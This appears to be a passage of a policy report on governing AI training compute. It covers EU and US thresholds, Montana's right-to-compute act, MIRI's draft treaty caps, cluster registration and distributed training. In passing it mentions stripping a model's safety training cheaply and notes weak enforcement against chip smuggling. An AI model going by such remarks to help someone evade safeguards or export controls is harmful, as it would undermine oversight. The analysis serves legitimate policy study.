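A wealthy hobbyist could reach the 10^23 threshold by renting one node for a year. An ordinary private user won't, and the month of node rental described earlier, which costs $17,280, provides only 8% of the compute needed. A well-funded start-up could reach the 10^25 threshold, and a large company could reach 10^26.

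Reaching a threshold will become easier for private users. The laws count operations regardless of precision, and an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so reaching a threshold in 8-bit arithmetic could cost about half as much. The EU guidelines also count the computing used to generate artificial training data, which someone who trains a model on another model's answers could easily overlook. Anyone who plans to spend more than about $30,000 on a run and publish the result in the EU should record the FLOP it uses.

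The United States has no equivalent federal threshold. Biden's executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but that requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that Kasanmascheff describes, would set federal minimum safeguards for powerful models. It was still a draft in November 2026.

### Montana's right to compute

Some American states have considered laws that protect private computing. Montana passed the first, which its governor signed on 17 April 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). The main provision, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), covers government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes, and that infringe on their rights to property and free expression.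 Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law. The Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) derive it from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. The government would have to show that it has an interest of the highest order and that no less restrictive measure would work.

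The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines "computational resources" to include almost anything that processes information, such as hardware, software, algorithms and cloud services. This clearly covers an accelerator at home and probably a rented one too. But the act restricts only government entities, which it defines as the state of Montana and its counties, cities and other subdivisions. It does not stop a landlord from banning a noisy server or a cloud company from closing an account.

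The act also lists interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data-centre buildings. It gives no complaints procedure, so an owner who objected to a local rule would probably have to go to court.

The enacted text only requires whoever uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure, such as a power station, to have a risk management policy. It does not require a shutdown mechanism or a yearly risk review, although the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which supports such laws, says the act does.

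### Similar bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, offers a model law, the *Right to Compute Act*, with nearly the same wording as Montana's. It has the same test and the same definition of computational resources, but leaves out Montana's section on critical infrastructure.

New Hampshire considered both a constitutional amendment and an ordinary law, but neither passed. The amendment, listed in LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025), would have provided that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

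The ordinary bill, HB 1124, got further. It follows ALEC's model, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records that a House committee backed it 15 to 0 and the full House passed it on 11 March. A Senate committee then voted 5 to 0 to refer it for further study, and the Senate agreed on 14 May. In practice this ended the bill for the session, and its supporters will have to introduce a new one.

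Ohio's HB 392 was introduced in July 2025, and a committee approved it with amendments on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* showed no vote by the full House as of August. The bill expires with the current legislature at the end of 2026. South Carolina's bill was in committee in March, according to the Mackinac Center. Montana's is the only one of these proposals known to have become law.

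### What a state law cannot do

Federal law overrides state law in the United States, and Montana's act says so. A Montanan who sends an H100 to China without a licence can't use the act's right to compute as a defence. The act also would not stop Congress from requiring a location tracker in every accelerator or a federal licence to own an accelerator.

The act doesn't bind other states either. A Montana company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and offered it in California would still have to comply with California's law.

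The act also protects users only weakly against Montana's own legislature, because it is an ordinary statute. A later legislature could repeal it or write an exception into a new law. New Hampshire's proposed amendment would have been much harder to undo, since changing that state's constitution takes three fifths of each chamber and two thirds of the voters.

The act is therefore most useful against state agencies and local governments, such as a county that bans home servers above a certain power. Chinault, in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, similarly expected the New Hampshire bill to prevent bans based only on the scale, energy use or intensity of computing. Nobody appears to have used Montana's act to overturn a restriction yet, so it's hard to know how strictly a court would apply the test.

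### Four people

A hobbyist in Montana buys a used MI210 from an American seller and runs a chat model on it. The sale is domestic, so it needs no export licence, and running a model doesn't count as training. Even if the card trained continuously at 40% of its peak, it would take about 44 years to reach 10^23 FLOP. The owner could use the state act to argue against a local ban on such hardware, but an ordinary noise limit would probably stand. If the hobbyist later sold the card abroad, the sale would probably need a licence if the buyer were in Brazil, but not if they were in Canada.

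A student in Germany fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on a rented H100 and publishes the weights. Germany isn't one of the countries that need an export licence, and the run is about 50,000 times too small to make the student a provider under the AI Act. The main risks are in the training data. If it contains private messages or copyrighted books, publishing a model that can repeat them may break data-protection or copyright law, however little compute the training used. Meta's licence also has conditions, such as including "Llama" in the new model's name.

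An American can rent an H100 on a marketplace with an email address and prepaid credit. No federal rule requires the marketplace to check who the customer is, and a single card would need to run for about 8,000 years to reach California's compute threshold. The machine may be in another country, whose law can apply to the data on it, so a renter with confidential data has reason to check the location before uploading. If the renter uses the card to break into someone's network, ordinary criminal law applies, and the marketplace's payment and login records can help the police.

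An exporter would need a US licence to sell an H100 to a buyer in China, and is very unlikely to apply for one to sell a single card. Dealers in China offer such chips, but some are smuggled, and US rules forbid anyone to buy or use a chip they know was exported illegally. American authorities can rarely enforce this against an individual in China, though a violation could cause trouble if that person travels or does business abroad. Renting from a foreign provider is safer, if the provider accepts the customer, because a single card is far below the 12 million TPP limit. Chinese law regulates generative AI services offered to the public, but its requirements generally don't cover a model that someone develops and uses privately.

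## Whether compute rules should cover private hardware

Current laws barely apply to someone with a single accelerator, and people who study AI policy disagree about whether they should. Some want rules only for the largest data centres, while others want a legal right to own and use computers. A third group wants to limit how much training anyone can do without supervision, and a fourth doubts that counting operations is a good way to find dangerous models.

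### Regulating only the largest users

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control AI hardware more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a cluster of thousands is hard to hide.

The first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale computing from the rules. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so rules for large clusters would affect almost no one. Supervising individuals would threaten their privacy and give governments power over an important resource. It would also do little about the most capable models, which only large companies can afford to train.

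Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale computing can be dangerous too. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and a similar model might help someone design a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues think compute rules can't reliably reach such cases, so governments need other policies for them. They also concede that consumer hardware may become harder to separate from the hardware that worries them, and they want regulators to review any threshold at least once a year.

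*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly calls thresholds one tool among many and treats tests of a model's abilities as a supplement to thresholds.

### Treating private computing as a right

Supporters of right-to-compute laws base their case on the owner's freedom. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute describes a computer as a tool that amplifies human thought, like an abacus or a slide rule. Barkley concludes that people should need no permission to own one, and that a government that wants to restrict it should first show a compelling reason, as Montana's law requires.

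Barkley denies that this would leave AI unregulated, since fraud and harassment would stay illegal and a state could still restrict computing for a strong enough reason. He also argues that laws against harmful conduct last longer than technical rules, which depend on assumptions about today's technology.

Enforcement after the fact works well for fraud, because a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but it works less well for a catastrophe. Sastry and colleagues think controls in advance make sense when the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Barkley's test could allow such controls, since preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but the government would have to prove that the danger is real and that the rule is no broader than necessary.

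### Capping training and registering clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI staff, contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might last for decades.

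The draft limits the number of FLOP used in training. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit, using the authors' assumption that they run at half the peak 8-bit speed. That is 2.5 times the speed assumed in earlier estimates in this report, which was 40% of the 16-bit peak.

| Training compute | What starts at this level | Time on 16 H100s | Rent at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
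| 10^22 FLOP | Reporting, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | $8,400 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days | $84,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | $840,000 |

Post-training normally means any training after a model's first long run. In the draft it also covers all further training of existing models, so fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B would count. The run on 100 million tokens described earlier would still be about 2,000 times too small to need monitoring.

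The draft also requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Registered clusters would have to be in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

Under the proposal, anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same FLOP limits but treated 30 days without a reply as approval.

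MIRI's *Summary* says that the limits exclude most household and personal use, and that 16 H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. This is true of people who own their hardware, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but less true of people who rent, because nearly every professional rental company has more than 16 H100s in one building. Even a small fine-tuning job on rented chips would therefore run in a monitored facility. The monitors could require the company to declare what its chips are doing and rerun some of the work to check.

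The draft also restricts some research regardless of the hardware used, including work on methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to train general-purpose AI. Participants in the NanoGPT speed-run pursue this goal on a tiny model. The treaty's technical body would have to decide whether such a hobby counts as restricted research, so the agreement could cover some private users who own no accelerators.

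### Doubting the thresholds themselves

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain to support a fixed threshold. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation while the model answers can make a small model as capable as an older large one. Hooker also points out that governments never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

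Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. A fivefold gain is still a problem for a fixed threshold, but a much smaller one than the difference in size suggests.

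*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, or fine-tune an existing one, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Either method can produce a capable model while staying below a compute threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as companies spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 of them will exceed 10^26. The same threshold can therefore be too strict for ordinary commercial models and too lenient for efficient small ones.

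Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, together with an index of several risk measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a model with a dangerous ability would no longer be regulated once enough larger models appeared, even though it would be no safer. The moving threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to examine the newest abilities first, but not MIRI, which wants to stop anyone from reaching a certain level of ability.

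### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Training methods improve, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. The time until a gap closes is:

years = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

Scher and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 that the compute needed falls threefold each year. Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher, at 6 and 16 times a year. The table shows how long three gaps would last at each rate. The second column could be the gap between MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP and California's threshold at 10^26. The other two columns compare Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP with private hardware running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

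| Yearly efficiency gain | Hundredfold gap | 16 H100s for a year (1,000-fold gap) | Eight H100s for a month (24,000-fold gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |

At the highest rate of algorithmic progress, it would take less than four years until someone could train a model as good as Grok 4 by renting one node for a month, at a cost of $17,280. Cheaper or faster chips would make this possible sooner.

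MIRI's hardware limit would have to fall at the same rate to remain equally strict. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 within three years at a threefold gain each year, and within two years at a sixfold gain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research, so the exemption for household hardware can last only if the research restrictions work.

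Private users may also catch up more slowly than these rates suggest because companies keep some improvements secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that this could considerably delay models trained on small budgets. These models would still catch up eventually, as long as the methods everyone can use keep improving at all.

### Why the gains may not reach small runs

The rates above come mainly from models of many sizes, and most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main calculation. Under this assumption, progress moves the whole line upwards on a graph of ability against the logarithm of training compute. But progress could also make the line steeper, so that large runs gain a lot and small ones gain little. The paper leaves the size of this effect to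 future work.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the line does become steeper. An earlier study had estimated that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where this gain came from, Gundlach's team removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute, and all the tested improvements together gave a gain of less than tenfold. After adding other improvements from published work, the team could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold for small runs.

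The largest difference came from the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger training runs of later years and concluded that the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of training text account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

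A hundredfold gain over those eleven years works out to only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, it would take more than 16 years for 16 H100s to close the thousandfold gap in the table, instead of 2.5 to 6.3 years.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than even the smallest GPT-2, so the results for large runs are extrapolations. According to the paper, published estimates of gains from better data are also highly uncertain. The NanoGPT speed-run provides some contrary evidence, since its entrants cut the training tokens that a small model needs by more than 90% in about nine months. But they were improving results on a single benchmark with a fixed target, and their starting point left a lot of room for improvement.

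Small runs may have gained less than large ones partly because companies with growing budgets looked for methods that work at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility and suggests that a lasting limit on compute might lead developers to make better use of small runs. A cap could therefore speed up improvements that make it less effective. Sastry and colleagues expect the extra effect to be modest, because developers already have strong reasons to save compute.

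Researchers could settle much of this by training models with the methods and data of 2020, 2023 and 2026, using several fixed amounts of compute, such as 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. They would have to compare the models on useful tasks as well as on loss. A run at 10^22 FLOP costs about $21,000 by the earlier estimate, so a university could afford the smaller runs and a public programme could fund the rest.

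None of this slows down a private user who downloads a finished model. The gap in training compute matters for someone who wants to build a new model without depending on released weights.

### Are 16 H100s too few to matter?

Critics of the draft object that nobody could build anything dangerous with 16 H100s. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about 1,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4, a model that has not caused a catastrophe. One critic suggests a limit of about 64 H100s. At that limit, such a run would take about fifty years, assuming a slower speed than Scher and colleagues do and a tenfold improvement in methods.

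The authors chose a limit of 16 H100s largely because it fits their training limits. A cluster of that size can reach the monitored level of training in a week but needs two years to reach the banned level, and they think such a long run would be impractical. A cluster of 64 would need only six months. They also wanted a limit that few individuals would exceed and that governments had some chance of enforcing, since smaller clusters are harder to find. The annotated draft says 16 is twice the limit MIRI's book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to fall to 8.

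The ban at 10^24 FLOP is therefore the part that needs defending. That threshold is slightly below the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In a post about the thresholds, MIRI says that it doesn't consider current frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake.

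One commenter on the post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 at its theoretical 16-bit peak would perform that much computation in about 28 hours, for about $84 in rent. In that case no limit on hardware could work, and the commenter concluded that plans should not depend on enforcing one.

The critics are right that 16 H100s pose little danger with the methods known today. MIRI's case depends on how those methods will improve and on who should bear the burden of proof. Right-to-compute supporters want the government to show a danger before it restricts anyone, while MIRI wants developers to stop because nobody can show that continuing is safe. A trusted laboratory could reduce the uncertainty about future methods by training the best model it can with 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP each year and testing it for dangerous abilities, though this wouldn't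 settle who should bear the burden of proof. Results that stayed far below those of the frontier models would strengthen the case for a higher limit, while rapid improvement would support MIRI.

### Many small clusters instead of one large one

A limit on each cluster achieves little if many small clusters can train a model together. The main obstacle to doing this is communication, because each machine works on different examples and then they all have to combine their gradients to keep their copies of the model the same. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one set of 16-bit gradients is 16 GB. Sending it takes about 0.02 seconds over a 900 GB/s NVLink connection, 5 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and 21 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Newer methods send less data, less often, but usually lose some efficiency.

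In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that training a model across a very large number of gaming cards was technically infeasible, though they thought this might change. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI released o1, argues that decentralised training is likely to improve because nearly everyone in AI would benefit. Large companies want to combine distant data centres, and universities want to share their small ones. The article still considers it unlikely that millions of people will train a leading model on their home computers.

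Open projects have grown quickly since then but remain small:

- Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens over the internet in late 2024. This takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.
- In 2025 its INTELLECT-2 project used contributors' machines for reinforcement learning on an existing model with 32 billion parameters.
- In early 2026 the Templar project released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula this takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

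Covenant-72B took about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but only about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Its participants reportedly used machines with eight B200s each. One such machine has more computing power than 16 H100s, so MIRI's draft would require its owner to register it. The project is good evidence that separate data-centre machines can train a large model together, but weak evidence that household computers can.

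MIRI tested its own draft against this problem in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), using a simulation based on published experiments. The simulation showed that limiting computing power alone left a loophole, so MIRI added a memory limit. A cluster would also need registration if its accelerators had more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and make it much easier to detect.

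The memory limit would affect AMD owners most, because AMD's accelerators have more memory relative to their speed. The next table shows how many accelerators someone could keep together without registering them. MIRI counts H100-equivalents by total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules.

| Accelerator | Maximum under the computing limit | Maximum under the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
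| MI210 | 87 | 20 |
| H100 PCIe | 20 | 16 |
| H100 SXM | 16 | 16 |
| MI300X | 12 | 6 |

A standard node of eight MI300Xs equals only about 10.6 H100s in computing power, but it has 1,536 GB of memory, so it would need to be registered under the new rule. A single MI210 is far below both limits. In MIRI's post, the memory limit applies to high-bandwidth memory, but the proposed definition uses the term "accelerator memory". The rule should specify which is correct, because gaming cards and small AI desktops use other kinds of memory.

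The simulation predicts results at scales that nobody has tried, and MIRI had not published the full report when it announced the change in April. Outside researchers would need the report to check the simulation's assumptions. They could also train the same model on the same data in one data centre and over the internet, then compare the time, cost and quality at several sizes. If the efficiency loss from training over the internet grew quickly with size, limits on single clusters would be much easier to defend.

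### Does inference need a cap?

MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that these models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They say that if somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures.

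The line between training and inference compute matters less if a model performs better with more inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that extra inference could make a model trained below a compute threshold as capable as one trained above it. A regulator could try to count both kinds of compute, but the total would depend on how each person used the model, so the developer couldn't calculate it in advance. The gains from more inference eventually level off, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much.

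A training cap is already too late to prevent some kinds of misuse. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, researchers got working attacks just by running GLM-5.3. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, so their draft only bans large modifications to them. An inference cap strict enough to prevent such attacks would have to cover small machines and paid services. Faster security updates would probably prevent more harm with less burden on ordinary users.

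The case for a cap is different if the main concern is superintelligence, because running models can help people find better training methods. Karpathy's agent did this at very small scale. If private agents found improvements that carried over to large models, MIRI would have to monitor inference or rely on its research ban alone.

The best evidence would come from testing the same model with 1, 100 and 10,000 times its usual amount of inference, on cyberattacks as well as AI research. If the scores level off early, training limits still separate weak models from strong ones reasonably well. If the scores keep rising up to the amount of inference that 16 H100s can provide, those limits miss much of the danger. Each new generation of models would need new tests, since the scores of models that make better use of long reasoning may level off later.

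### What registration would cost

How burdensome registration is depends mostly on how much compute triggers it. Sastry and colleagues think identity checks on cloud customers who buy very large amounts of compute would barely affect consumers' privacy. However, they warn that a central record of chip ownership would attract thieves, and that remote switches for disabling chips could create new security weaknesses. Powerful companies might also use government control over compute against their competitors.

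The draft treaty would require much more than identity checks. Each government would have to register its covered clusters within 120 days, listing the chips' location, type and serial numbers, and update the list every 90 days. Any transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

Taken literally, the rule on transfers would apply even to someone selling one used MI210. But under the accompanying commentary, governments need only make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and need not register every chip. Another rule counts a broken chip as working until an official certifies its destruction, and bans salvaging parts without permission. Hobbyists who repair discarded hardware would want clear exemptions from both.

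Enforcement also becomes more intrusive as clusters get smaller. For each cluster size, the next table gives the paper's estimates of how quickly a cluster could reach the 10^24 ban, when governments would have registered all clusters of that size, and which methods would help most to find them.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | All registered by | Useful methods within a country |
|---|---|---|---|
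| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, sting operations |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Sixteen H100 modules draw about 11 kW, roughly as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car, so electricity bills wouldn't reliably reveal them. MIRI itself says clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. Governments would have to rely on some owners coming forward and use informants, undercover buyers and searches to find the rest.

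Hyperdimensional warns that attempts to control AI development could resemble the "War on Drugs" and drive development out of sight. The comparison fits small clusters better than large ones. A company can't easily hide a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, but a small firm that fears inspections could avoid reporting its 20 accelerators. If such firms then bought their chips from smugglers, governments would know less about who owns compute than they do now.

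Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal limits and shared international control to reduce the danger. They argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain far more power than any register would give a government. This is a good reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts it is coming.

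The draft is meant to limit the burden on owners. Someone with a covered cluster would have to move it to a monitored building, but would still own it and could use it remotely for permitted work. This would be a minor inconvenience for a company that already uses remote servers, but a serious loss for a hospital or laboratory that bought its own hardware to keep confidential data on the premises.

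Nobody appears to have measured the burden of registering clusters this small. A country could test this with a trial among universities, which already keep purchase records and have less reason than private owners to hide their hardware. Comparing the register with those records would show how many clusters it missed, and the trial could also record the staff time needed and any leaks of confidential data. The results would probably overstate how well registration would work for private owners, who are harder to find and have more to fear from an inspection. If universities reported only half of their clusters, a limit of 16 H100s would be very hard to enforce on anyone else.
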